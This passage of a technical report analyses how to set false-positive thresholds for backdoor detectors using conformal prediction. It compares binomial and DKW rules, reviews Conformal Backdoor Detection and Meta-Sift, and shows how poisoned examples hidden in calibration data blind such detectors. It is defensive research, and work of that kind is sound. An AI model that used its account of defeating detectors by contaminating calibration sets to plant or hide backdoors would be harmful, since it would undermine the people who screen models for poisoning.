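Bates and colleagues state the same rule. The relative spread of the false-positive rate depends almost entirely on ℓ, the rank of the threshold counted from the highest calibration score. The spread is about 100% if the threshold is the highest score, about 20% if it is the 25th highest, and about 10% if it is the 100th highest. To find 100 high-scoring examples, a defender has to collect thousands of ordinary ones with lower scores, but those otherwise have almost no effect on the spread.

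A relative spread of 10% therefore needs about 100/α examples:

| Target rate α | Examples for a 10% relative spread | Typical deviation from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.01 points |

These sizes are about 100 times the smallest usable ones, at which ℓ is 1 and the relative spread is about 100%.

A relative spread of 10% is also a modest standard, since about a third of calibration sets will deviate by more than that. A defender who wants nine sets in ten to be within 10% of the target needs about 2.7 times as many examples. Marques F. has calculated the minimum sizes exactly for several targets and tolerances:

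| Target rate α | Tolerance | 90% of sets | 95% of sets | 99% of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 2,429 | 3,448 | 5,958 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 9,733 | 13,821 | 23,875 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1,270 | 1,806 | 3,132 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 5,125 | 7,278 | 12,578 |

For a fixed tolerance in percentage points, a lower target false-positive rate needs fewer clean examples, which can mislead a defender with a low target. At a target of 1%, a tolerance of one point allows any rate from 0% to 2%, so a detector could never raise an alarm, or raise twice as many false alarms as planned, and still be within tolerance. Keeping the rate within 0.1 points of a 1% target for nine in ten calibration sets takes about 27,000 clean examples per set.

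### Whether 1,000 examples are enough

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a common rule of thumb that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. This is based on a target error rate of 10%, for which 1,000 examples typically give a true rate between 8% and 12%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), a paper on labelling biological cells, repeats the advice for the same target and calculates that about 96% of calibration sets give a true rate in that range.

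Backdoor detectors often need a low false-positive target, and the true rate can exceed a low target by a larger proportion. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with 1,600 clean examples. At a target of 10%, they consider a true rate above 12% very unlikely, and the Beta distribution puts its probability at about 0.5%. At a target of 1%, they say a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible. Its probability is about 3%, even though it exceeds the target by more than half, compared with a fifth in the first case.

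With 1,000 examples, the results at four targets are:

| Target rate α | Rank of the threshold from the top (ℓ) | Relative spread | Middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance that the true rate is over 1.5 times the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% | 8.5% to 11.6% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 50 | 14% | 3.9% to 6.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 31% | 0.54% to 1.57% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 0.005% to 0.30% | 22% |

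The advice is sound for targets of 5% and 10%, unless the defender needs the rate to be within a percentage point or less of the target. It may also be adequate at 1%. For example, a team that expects 100 false alarms a day and can review 200 could handle the 157 it would get if the true rate were 1.57%. At 0.1%, the threshold is the highest of the 1,000 scores, and the defender knows little more about the true rate than that it is probably below 0.3%.

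The figure of 1,000 also refers only to the examples used to set one threshold. It excludes examples used to fit the score, and setting a separate threshold for each class of image leaves fewer examples for each one. If 1,000 examples are divided equally among ten classes, each threshold is set using 100. At a target false-positive rate of 5%, each class then has a 5% chance of a true rate above 8.9%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten classes exceeds 8.9%.

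A defender can choose an acceptable range for the false-positive rate and calculate the probability that the true rate will be inside it, instead of relying on a round number. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on control systems, proposes this calculation for an outlier detector, to help decide how much data to collect for a new application.

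### Independent examples

The average guarantee requires only that the calibration examples and a new clean input be exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their result for independent draws and warn that exchangeability is not enough for a statement about one calibration set. For example, suppose a defender has exactly 101 clean examples, shuffles them and calibrates on 100. The remaining example is exchangeable with the others, so the average guarantee holds. But the calibration set determines which example remains, so the false-positive rate for that set is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the remaining example exceeds the threshold.

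Marques F. nevertheless derives the Beta distribution from exchangeability, by assuming that the sequence of clean inputs could continue forever. The two results are compatible because, by de Finetti's theorem, an endless exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one distribution, which may itself have been chosen at random. For a deployed model with a long stream of queries, exchangeability is therefore enough for the long-run false-positive rate to follow the Beta distribution.

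A more common problem is a calibration set full of near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video or repeated visits to one screen of an app. Ramos and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which the n examples fall into b independent groups and the examples in each group have practically the same score. The true false-positive rate then varies as if the defender had only b examples.

Suppose a defender collects 1,000 screenshots, ten from each of 100 screens, and the ten screenshots of each screen get similar scores. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th highest score, which belongs to the fifth highest-scoring screen. The true rate has a standard deviation of 2.15 percentage points, the same as with 100 independent examples, rather than the 0.69 points the defender would expect from 1,000.

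Duplicates can also break the average guarantee. If the 1,000 screenshots come from 50 screens, with 20 copies of each, and the target is 1%, the threshold is the tenth highest score. The top 20 scores all come from one screen, so the threshold equals the highest of 50 independent scores. A clean screenshot of a new screen exceeds it with probability 1/51, or 1.96%, nearly twice the target. Fifty screens are too few for a 1% target, even with 1,000 screenshots. In real data, the examples in a group, such as screenshots of one screen, differ somewhat, so the effective number of examples is between the number of groups and the total number of examples.

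### An unstable rate and a coarse choice of targets

A small calibration set makes the true false-positive rate unstable and also restricts the average rates that the defender can choose. Without randomisation, the average rate is always a multiple of 1/(n + 1). With 100 examples, the options start at 0.99%, 1.98% and 2.97%, so a defender whose reviewers could handle a rate of 1.5% must choose 0.99%. With 1,000 examples, the steps are about 0.1 percentage points, and the same defender can choose 1.499%.

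The defender can calculate the loss from these steps before collecting any data, and the loss never raises the average false-positive rate above the target. The instability can move the rate for a particular calibration set above or below the target, and the defender cannot tell which from the calibration scores.

As the calibration set grows, the steps also shrink faster than the standard deviation of the true rate, because step size is proportional to 1/n and the standard deviation to 1/√n. At a low target, the standard deviation is about √ℓ steps. At a 1% target, both are about one point with 100 examples. With 10,000 examples, a step is 0.01 points and the standard deviation is 0.10 points, so only the variation in the true rate still matters.

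Choosing n so that α(n + 1) is a whole number removes the rounding loss, but the true false-positive rate still varies from one calibration set to another. With 199 clean examples and a 1% target, its standard deviation is 0.70 percentage points. More independent clean examples reduce this variation. A defender who can't get more can choose a threshold strict enough to keep the true rate below the target for most calibration sets, which also lowers the average rate.

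Randomised p-values also remove only the coarseness, so the true false-positive rate still varies between calibration sets. With 49 clean examples and a 1% target, the randomised rule flags half of the inputs that score above all 49. The true rate for one calibration set is therefore half the share of clean inputs that score above its highest example. The true rate exceeds 2% if that share exceeds 4%, which happens with probability 0.96⁴⁹, or 13.5%. The ordinary rule with 100 examples has almost the same chance of exceeding 2%.

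## Choosing a threshold that holds for your own calibration set

With 1,000 clean examples and a target rate α of 5%, the ordinary conformal threshold gives a true false-positive rate above 5% for about 48% of calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical use of a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, and highlights one that applies to the particular set drawn. To get this second guarantee, the defender chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the true rate exceeds α, and raises the threshold until that probability is at most δ.

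### The exact binomial rule

Suppose the threshold is the rth highest calibration score. By the binomial formula that Vovk proved, the true false-positive rate exceeds α with probability P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1), where the binomial variable counts the calibration examples in the highest-scoring share α of all clean inputs. The defender therefore takes the largest r for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ.

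With 100 clean examples and α = 5%, the binomial variable is 0 with probability 0.6%, at most 1 with probability 3.7%, and at most 2 with probability 11.8%. So for δ = 5%, r is 2 and the threshold is the second highest score. The ordinary procedure uses the fifth highest, which gives a true rate above 5% for 44% of calibration sets.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give this rule for classifiers where one kind of error matters more than the other. In a simulation, they drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples, half from each class on average, and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the protected class in that data set was misclassified. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.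 The binomial rule kept the true error rate below 5% with the intended probability of at least 95%.

For continuous scores, the rule is exact in that no lower-ranked calibration score would satisfy the condition. It is the ordinary conformal procedure run at a stricter target of r/(n + 1), so existing software can apply it. With 1,000 examples and α = δ = 5%, r is 39, and the defender enters a target of 39/1,001, or 3.9%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues also adjust the quantile to get a useful guarantee from small data sets.

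A smaller δ makes the threshold only slightly more conservative. With the same 1,000 examples and α = 5%, the average false-positive rate is 4.1% for δ = 10%, 3.9% for δ = 5% and 3.5% for δ = 1%.

The rule needs more clean examples than the average guarantee does. Even the highest calibration score fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). For δ = 5%:

| Target rate α | Smallest n, average guarantee | Smallest n, guarantee for one calibration set |
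|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues also give a minimum sample size of 59 for α = δ = 5%. They list 45 for α = 10% with δ = 5%, and 29 for α = 5% with δ = 10%, but their formula gives 29 for the first pair and 45 for the second.

Researchers who compare backdoor detectors have mostly not chosen thresholds that hold for their own calibration set. In their 2026 experiments, Kou and colleagues gave every detector an ordinary conformal threshold, which bounds only the average false-positive rate. They report that none of the six earlier methods they compared, including STRIP, was originally published with a finite-sample bound.

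### What the guarantee does not allow

The binomial rule needs independent clean examples, and the defender must fix α and δ before seeing the calibration scores. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise a paper on control systems for letting these numbers depend on the calibration data.

They also describe a subtler misreading, using a detector that scores each input 0 or 1. Suppose 6% of clean inputs score 1. The defender has 59 clean examples and sets α = δ = 5%, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. If any example scores 1, the threshold is 1 and the detector never flags anything. If all 59 score 0, which happens for 0.94⁵⁹ = 2.6% of calibration sets, the detector flags every input that scores 1, and its true false-positive rate is 6%.

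The guarantee holds, since the false-positive rate exceeds 5% for only 2.6% of calibration sets, but only because the detector is usually switched off. Whenever it is on, its false-positive rate is above 5%. The 95% describes the whole procedure, including the calibration sets that leave the detector off, so a defender whose detector is on can't conclude that it has a 95% chance of meeting the target. To estimate the false-positive rate of a fixed yes-or-no detector, Coppola and Mazo recommend a standard confidence interval for a proportion, computed from the number of alarms on clean examples.

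### The looser bound in Conformal Backdoor Detection

Xian and colleagues brought a guarantee of this kind to backdoor detection in 2023, in a method called Conformal Backdoor Detection. They choose the threshold λ so that

F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where F̂(λ) is the share of calibration scores at or below λ and log is the natural logarithm. Without the square root, λ would be the score that a share α of the calibration examples exceed. The square root is a safety margin that moves λ further up.

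The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of a sample at or below each value is within this margin of the true share, for all values simultaneously. The true share of clean inputs that score above λ is then at most α, the sum of the margin and the share of calibration scores above λ.

With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 5%, the DKW margin is 4.3 percentage points. That leaves 0.7% of the calibration scores, or seven, above the threshold, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score. The detector then flags 8/1,001 = 0.8% of clean inputs on average, compared with 3.9% under the binomial rule. Both rules are meant to let the false-positive rate exceed 5% for at most one calibration set in 20, but under the DKW rule this happens for fewer than one in a trillion.

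If the margin exceeds α, Xian and colleagues use the highest calibration score, and their theorem no longer applies. For δ = 5%, the theorem needs 738 examples at α = 5% and 18,445 at α = 1%. The table gives the average false-positive rate under each rule for δ = 5%, with an asterisk where the DKW rule falls back on the highest score:

| n | Binomial, α = 5% | DKW, α = 5% | Binomial, α = 1% | DKW, α = 1% |
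|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98% | 0.99%* | no threshold | 0.99%* |
| 500 | 3.39% | 0.20%* | 0.40% | 0.20%* |
| 1,000 | 3.90% | 0.80% | 0.50% | 0.10%* |
| 10,000 | 4.64% | 3.65% | 0.84% | 0.01%* |

The fallback is safer than the theorem implies. In every starred case except 100 examples at a 1% target, the highest score also satisfies the binomial condition, so the guarantee holds. However, the resulting detector hardly ever raises an alarm.

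The DKW margin is too wide because it is the same everywhere in the distribution, while sampling error is smaller in the tail. With 1,000 examples, the share of a sample below the median has a standard deviation of 1.58 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for the share in the top 5%. The DKW margin of 4.3 points is therefore about six standard deviations at the 5% target. The binomial rule uses a margin of 1.1 points, or 1.6 standard deviations.

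The DKW margin is wide mainly because the inequality ignores how small α is. The inequality also covers errors in both directions, although the defender cares only about a threshold that is too low, but dropping the other direction reduces the margin only to 3.9 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which Vovk used for a simpler version of the same guarantee, covers a single threshold and still gives 3.9 points, because it also ignores how small α is. To come equally close to α, the DKW rule needs roughly 15 times as many examples as the binomial rule at a 5% target and roughly 70 times as many at 1%.

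### How Xian and colleagues score an input

Conformal Backdoor Detection tests the null hypothesis that the model's internal representation φ(z) of an input z has the same distribution as for clean inputs. Xian and colleagues usually use the output of the last pooling layer as φ(z) for image classifiers. With the language model BERT, they use the vector that summarises the whole text.

As in one part of the detector by Kou and colleagues, the suspicion score is a scaled distance from the average clean representation:

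s(z) = (φ(z) − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(z) − μ), with M = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I.

Here μ and S are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean representations, d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S)/d is the average variance per dimension, and I is the identity matrix. With β = 0, this is the usual squared Mahalanobis distance. It is unstable when d is large compared with the number of examples, because the measured variance is then almost zero in some directions, and dividing by it inflates the score. Shrinkage, which mixes in the identity matrix, keeps the variance in every direction away from zero.

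Xian and colleagues motivate the score with an optimality proof for a simple case in which the clean data are normally distributed, the classifier is linear, and the trigger adds a fixed vector of known length to every input. The most effective trigger then points in the same direction as the classifier's weights, so a defender who knows the classifier can work out the trigger and build the most powerful test against it. But the best score in that proof uses the trigger, which the practical score leaves out, so the proof gives little evidence of how well the practical score detects attacks.

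Xian and colleagues tested ten attacks on each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), using 1,000 clean validation examples and repeating every experiment ten times. They report detection as AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned input scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

On the photographs, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.0, compared with 0.39 to 1.0 for STRIP. On the traffic signs, it was at least 0.90 for seven attacks and 0.87, 0.76 and 0.71 for the other three, while STRIP ranged from 0.33 to 0.99. Xian and colleagues also built an attack that keeps poisoned representations close to clean ones in Mahalanobis distance, which reduced the AUROC on the signs to 0.82. For the hardest attack on the signs, the AUROC fell from 0.77 at β = 0.3 to 0.67 at β = 0.6, although they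 report that the choice of β makes minimal difference.

They varied the target false-positive rate from 0 to 100% and plotted the mean measured rate over the ten runs. They report that the rates consistently matched the theoretical bound, with standard errors below one percentage point. This is weaker support for their theorem than it appears, because a mean over runs tests the average guarantee, whereas the theorem concerns how often a single run exceeds α. Also, with 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the DKW margin should put the measured rate about four points below the target. The reported match is what the ordinary threshold would produce, although a four-point gap is hard to see on a scale from 0 to 100%.

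### One validation set used twice

Xian and colleagues define the score using μ and S computed from the same validation set that is used to set the threshold. The calibration examples therefore tend to score lower than new clean inputs, as with any score calibrated on the data used to fit it, but the theorem assumes that both have the same distribution.

An example that would score q when left out of the covariance matrix scores about q/(1 + (1 − β)q/n) when included, by a standard formula for updating a matrix inverse. Including examples in the matrix therefore does little harm as long as their scores are small compared with n.

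Suppose the representation has 512 dimensions, as in ResNet18, the network in the main image experiments, and clean inputs vary independently and equally in all of them. With 1,000 calibration examples and β = 0.5, new clean inputs score about 577 on average, with a standard deviation of about 38, but the calibration examples average only about 448. A threshold near 485 flags 5% of the calibration examples but about 99% of new clean inputs. If clean inputs vary in only ten directions, typical scores are near 20, and the fitting lowers the calibration scores by about 1%, which is harmless. Real representations are usually much closer to the second case, but the theorem is supposed to hold for both.

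Xian and colleagues choose β to limit this problem. They divide the validation set into two parts, fit the score on the larger part, and look for a β at which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no difference between the scores of the two parts. The test compares the two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative shares. They use β = 0.5 for the photographs and traffic signs, and 0.7 for text.

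β can pass the test even when the threshold is unsound. With parts of 700 and 300 examples, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the gap exceeds about nine percentage points. A threshold that 5% of the fitted examples exceed could therefore be exceeded by nearly 14% of the others without the test rejecting β.

It is safer to fit μ and S on one half of the clean examples and calibrate on the other. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a software package whose standard procedure makes this split. It also offers methods that reuse examples for fitting and calibration in turn, but their guarantees are not equivalent to the exact guarantee from splitting.

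The split makes the binomial rule only slightly more conservative. At a 5% target, calibrating on 500 examples instead of 1,000 lowers the average false-positive rate from 3.9% to 3.4%. Under the DKW rule, 500 examples are too few for the theorem to apply, and the fallback flags only 0.2% of clean inputs.

### Adjusted p-values for thresholds chosen later

The binomial rule covers only one target chosen in advance. A defender may want to look at the scores first, or to try 1%, then 2%, and keep whichever gives a manageable number of alarms. The chance that at least one of these thresholds has a false-positive rate above its target is then higher than δ, and the defender may pick that one.

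For a short list of targets, dividing δ among them is enough. With three targets and an overall δ of 5%, each gets 1.67%. At 1,000 examples, the average rate for the 5% target then falls from 3.9% to 3.6%.

Bates and colleagues handle all thresholds at once by replacing each conformal p-value with a larger one, which they call calibration-conditional. An ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) corresponds to using the ith highest calibration score as the threshold, and the true false-positive rate of that threshold behaves like the ith smallest of n independent uniform numbers. They choose limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n sorted numbers are below their limits, and then replace i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

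One valid choice of limits comes from a generalised form of Simes' inequality:

bᵢ = 1 − [δ × (n + 1 − i)(n − i)⋯(n + 2 − i − k) / (n(n − 1)⋯(n + 1 − k))]^(1/k), with k = n/2.

In their example, with n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377. An input with that score raises an alarm at a target of 4% but no longer at 3%. The table compares this adjustment with the bound for a single threshold fixed in advance and with the DKW inequality:

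| Ordinary p-value | One threshold, exact | All thresholds, Simes | All thresholds, DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 0.040 |
| 0.025 | 0.0315 | 0.0377 | 0.064 |

By the formula in Bates and colleagues, DKW would raise the smallest p-value to 1/1,000 + √(log(20)/2,000), or about 0.04, although they state that it would be more than 0.1. Their conclusion still holds, because 0.04 is nearly nine times the Simes value.

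The Simes limits are tight for the smallest p-values and loose for larger ones. At a fixed target, the average false-positive rate stays below three quarters of α no matter how many clean examples the defender collects. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend limits found by simulation, which follow the Simes limits for the smallest p-values and are tighter for larger ones. Computing these limits for 10,000 examples takes a few seconds.

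The same limits bound the false-positive rate at any threshold on the raw score. In one simulation with 1,000 calibration examples, Bates and colleagues used the curve of these limits to show that flagging every input with a score above 0.5 (using this report's score direction) keeps the rate below 2.5%, with 90% confidence. They could have chosen a different threshold after seeing the curve, and its limit would have held with the same confidence.

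Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the share of clean inputs that the detector flags in a batch of known size, again at all thresholds at once. They repeatedly simulate the calibration and batch scores with uniform random numbers, compute the p-values and record how far the flagged share strays. Their method needs only exchangeability when no scores are tied, and its bounds are tighter than those from DKW-type inequalities.

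### The cost in missed attacks

How many more attacks a stricter threshold misses depends on how well the score separates poisoned inputs from clean ones. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned scores have the same shape with a higher mean. A mean of 2 matches the simulation by Tong and colleagues, and a mean of 4 represents a much better detector. With 1,000 clean examples and δ = 5%, the detection rates at each rule's average false-positive rate are:

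| Target rate α | Rule | Average false-positive rate | Detection rate, mean 2 | Detection rate, mean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ordinary | 5.0% | 64% | 99% |
| 5% | Binomial | 3.9% | 59% | 99% |
| 5% | DKW | 0.8% | 34% | 94% |
| 1% | Ordinary | 1.0% | 37% | 95% |
| 1% | Binomial | 0.5% | 28% | 92% |
| 1% | DKW | 0.1% | 14% | 82% |

The binomial rule lowers the weaker detector's detection rate by about five percentage points at a 5% target and nine points at 1%. The DKW rule eliminates about half or more of its detections at either target.

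Bates and colleagues measured how much their adjusted p-values reduce detection on real outlier data. One input in ten was an outlier, and the aim was to keep false alarms to 20% of all alarms. That aim depends on very small p-values, so the adjustment reduces detection more than it would at a fixed 5% target. On credit card fraud, the average detection rate fell from 68% to 61%, while the 90th percentile of the false-alarm share across calibration sets fell from 22.8% to 20.2%, almost down to the target. On handwritten digits, with about 1,100 calibration examples, detection fell from 42% to 10%. On the space shuttle data, where the detector separated outliers almost perfectly, detection stayed at 98%.

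The binomial rule lowers the detection rate less when there are more clean examples. For the weaker detector in the table, 10,000 clean examples would bring the detection rate under the binomial rule to within two percentage points of the rate under the ordinary threshold at a 5% target.

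## Obtaining clean examples, and what hidden poison among them does

All of these thresholds depend on examples that the defender knows to be clean, and many published defences assume the defender has them. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, object that developers increasingly train models on data from the Internet or vendors, where the whole source is untrusted. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, design their defence for users who have only the suspect dataset, because a completely clean extra set may not be available.

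### Trusted sources and matching sources

The safest examples come from people the defender trusts, such as staff who photograph road signs or operate a phone while software records each screen. Collecting each example takes labour, and a 1% target for the false-positive rate with a relative spread of 10% requires about 10,000 of them. Staff may also use a phone differently from the public, so their examples may not match live inputs.

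Earlier live inputs are the best match for new ones. For a deployed model, the query log contains them. For a training set, the equivalent is a random sample of the set itself. These examples match because they arrive by the same route as the inputs to be screened, but an attacker uses that route too. Accepting inputs only from trusted people removes the attacker but also changes the data.

The danger depends on how common the poison is. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the text. If documents are of similar length, only about one in 600 random samples of 1,000 documents would include a poisoned one, so the defender could reasonably use such a sample unchecked. In some of the image datasets that Zeng and colleagues tested, 20% of all images were poisoned, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 poisoned images. A query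 log has no typical share of poisoned inputs, because anyone who can send queries can change that share.

Another source is data saved before outsiders could contribute, such as photographs from before a company accepted public uploads. Such data is easy to obtain if someone kept it, but it becomes outdated, and the cut-off date has to be right. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that malicious edits to Wikipedia can enter a periodic snapshot before the community corrects them.

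A defender can also generate synthetic examples with a simulator or a generative model. This gives an unlimited supply with no direct contributions from outsiders, although a generator trained on public data may have learned from poisoned examples. The main difficulty is that the threshold for a low false-positive target depends on the most unusual clean inputs, which a generator may rarely produce. Suppose it never produces the 5% of clean inputs with the highest suspicion scores but matches the rest perfectly. A threshold set for a 1% target would then flag all of that 5%, plus 1% of the remaining 95%, for a total of 5.95% of clean inputs.

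### Manual inspection

Zeng and colleagues measured how well people find poisoned images. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 small photographs and used a different attack on each dataset to poison 10% of its images. They then recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies, and each expert inspected one dataset and decided whether each image was clean and matched its label.

The experts missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average when attacks changed both the picture and the label. They missed more than 86%, which is close to guessing, when attacks changed only the picture. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. At these rates, keeping only the images that pass inspection would reduce a 10% poisoned share to about 1.3% if the attack changed both picture and label, but only to about 9.5% if it changed the picture alone.

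The study used a single collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, and people might do better with larger ones. Also, if inspectors reject strange clean images more often than ordinary ones, the remaining set has too few high scores and the threshold is too low, as with synthetic data.

### Automatic sifting

Software can also search a suspect dataset for examples that are probably clean. The five existing methods that Zeng and colleagues tried often did worse than picking at random. In one test, an attack had poisoned 10% of a class, and a method selected 100 images by comparing them with a reconstructed typical member of that class. All 100 were poisoned.

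Meta-Sift relies on the observation that a model trained on clean examples predicts poisoned ones badly. It looks for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights while training the model on the weighted data. It does this several times, averages the weights over randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and keeps the examples with the highest weights in each class.

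Meta-Sift selected 1,000 clean photographs from a set of 50,000 under each of 12 attacks. When Zeng and colleagues altered poisoned images so that they would receive high weights, the top 1,000 still contained no poisoned images. The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in each class, and it can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset.

A sifted set can be clean and still be wrong for calibration, because it is not a random sample of clean inputs. Two methods for removing backdoors worked slightly better with sifted images than with randomly chosen clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that sifting tends to select consistent images, since the selected ones kept high weights after random changes. Such images help a method that repairs a model, but a calibration set made of them would probably contain too few high scores and lead to more false alarms than intended.

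Later methods also select examples that look trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues start with a few examples from each class that behave consistently across the layers of a network. They then make the model unlearn these while it learns the rest, and add the examples on which its error becomes largest. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses the pretrained model CLIP to check whether labels fit their images. Its theoretical guarantee applies only when the scoring functions are fixed independently of the examples they score, and the published implementation does not meet this condition. Some methods that split a dataset start from a small trusted set, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that they are sensitive to how representative that set is.

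### How hidden poison moves the threshold

Suppose the calibration set contains n₀ clean examples and n₁ poisoned ones that the defender believes are clean. This is contamination. A new clean input is exchangeable with the n₀ clean examples but not with the poisoned ones. For this case, Bashari and colleagues prove that

false-positive rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the poisoned examples that score at or below the threshold.

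The bound comes from counting positions. With n = n₀ + n₁, at most α(n + 1) positions in the combined order can trigger an alarm. If poisoned examples occupy h of these, at most α(n + 1) − h are left for clean scores. The new clean input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n₀ + 1 clean scores, so it triggers an alarm with probability at most (α(n + 1) − h)/(n₀ + 1). Substituting n₁(1 − F) for the average of h gives the formula.

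With 980 clean examples, 20 poisoned ones and a 5% false-positive target, about 50 positions can trigger an alarm. If all the poisoned examples score above the threshold, they take 20 of these positions and the bound on the false-positive rate falls to 3.1%. If they all score below it, the bound rises only to 5.1%, because 20 extra calibration examples add only one alarm position. The bound is below the target whenever more than a share α of the poisoned examples score above the threshold, as they should if the detector works well.

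Physicists have the same problem when they look for new particles, because the data they use as background may contain some of the signal. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) concludes that such contamination reduces sensitivity but leaves the error control intact, and describes this as failing safe. That description suits particle physics, where announcing a particle that does not exist is the more serious mistake, but it does not suit backdoor defence, where a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

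According to the same paper, the false-positive rate can exceed the target if the contamination is adversarial, has low scores, or enters the data used to train the score. The first case matters if an attacker can also influence which clean examples the defender collects, because the bound assumes these are a random sample.

Poisoned examples can do far more damage in the data used to fit a detector than in the calibration set. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that relies on 100 clean images and normally catches 99.95% of poisoned ones. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%. If the defender used 100 examples only to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive target, one high-scoring poisoned example among them would lower the average false-positive rate from 4.95% to 4%. A defender with two imperfect sources of clean data should therefore consider fitting the score on the purer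 one, such as a sifted set, and calibrating on the more representative one.

### How contamination causes missed attacks

The threshold is the ℓth highest calibration score. A detector that scores every poisoned input above every clean one catches every poisoned input if the calibration set contains fewer than ℓ poisoned examples, because the threshold is still a clean example's score. If there are ℓ or more, the threshold is a poisoned example's score. The detector then never flags a clean input, and it flags a new input with the same trigger with probability only ℓ/(n₁ + 1).

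For a calibration set of 1,000 examples, ℓ is 50 at a 5% target, 10 at 1% and 1 at 0.1%. If 20 of those examples are poisoned, this otherwise perfect detector still catches every attack at the 5% target, but it catches only 10 in 21 (48%) at 1% and 1 in 21 (about 5%) at 0.1%.

Real scores overlap, so the loss is more gradual. The next table uses the same normally distributed scores as the comparison of threshold rules, with a mean of 2 or 4 for poisoned inputs. It gives detection rates for a large calibration set, if the hidden examples carry the same trigger as later attacks:

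| Poisoned share of the calibration set | α = 5%, mean 2 | α = 5%, mean 4 | α = 1%, mean 2 | α = 1%, mean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 99% | 37% | 95% |
| 1% | 62% | 99% | 32% | 85% |
| 2% | 59% | 98% | 27% | 50% |
| 5% | 52% | 92% | 17% | 20% |

At a 1% false-positive target, the better detector loses more detection power because it gives nearly all the hidden poison scores at the top of the calibration set. With 5% contamination, it is barely better than the weaker detector.

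Collecting more examples from the same source does not help, because the number of poisoned examples grows as fast as ℓ. The loss depends mainly on how the poisoned share compares with α. Stricter thresholds are also easier to corrupt. With 1,000 examples, the binomial rule at δ = 5% uses the 39th highest score for a 5% target and the 5th highest for a 1% target, so fewer poisoned examples are needed to set the 1% threshold. The DKW rule uses the highest score at a 1% target, so a single poisoned example can set the threshold.

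Bashari and colleagues measured the loss in detection on real images. Their clean inputs were small photographs, and their outliers were images from six other collections, not inputs with triggers. With 3,000 calibration images, 5% of them outliers, and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate averaged 0.4%. When the outliers were photographs of house numbers, the detector caught 13.7% of them. Removing every outlier from the calibration set raised this to about 30%.

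### Deleting or checking the highest scores

The simplest remedy, deleting the highest calibration scores on the assumption that they are poisoned, can raise the false-positive rate because some clean examples also score high. Suppose all 1,000 examples are clean and the defender deletes the top 20. For a 5% target, the threshold is then the 69th highest of the original scores, and the average false-positive rate is 6.9%. For a 1% target, the threshold is the 29th highest, and the average rate is 2.9%.

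Bashari and colleagues propose checking the highest scores by hand instead. Their method, Label-Trim, works as follows:

1. Score all the calibration examples.
2. Have a person label the m examples with the highest scores.
3. Remove those that the person labels as outliers, and keep the clean ones however high they score.
4. Compute the threshold from the remaining examples in the usual way.

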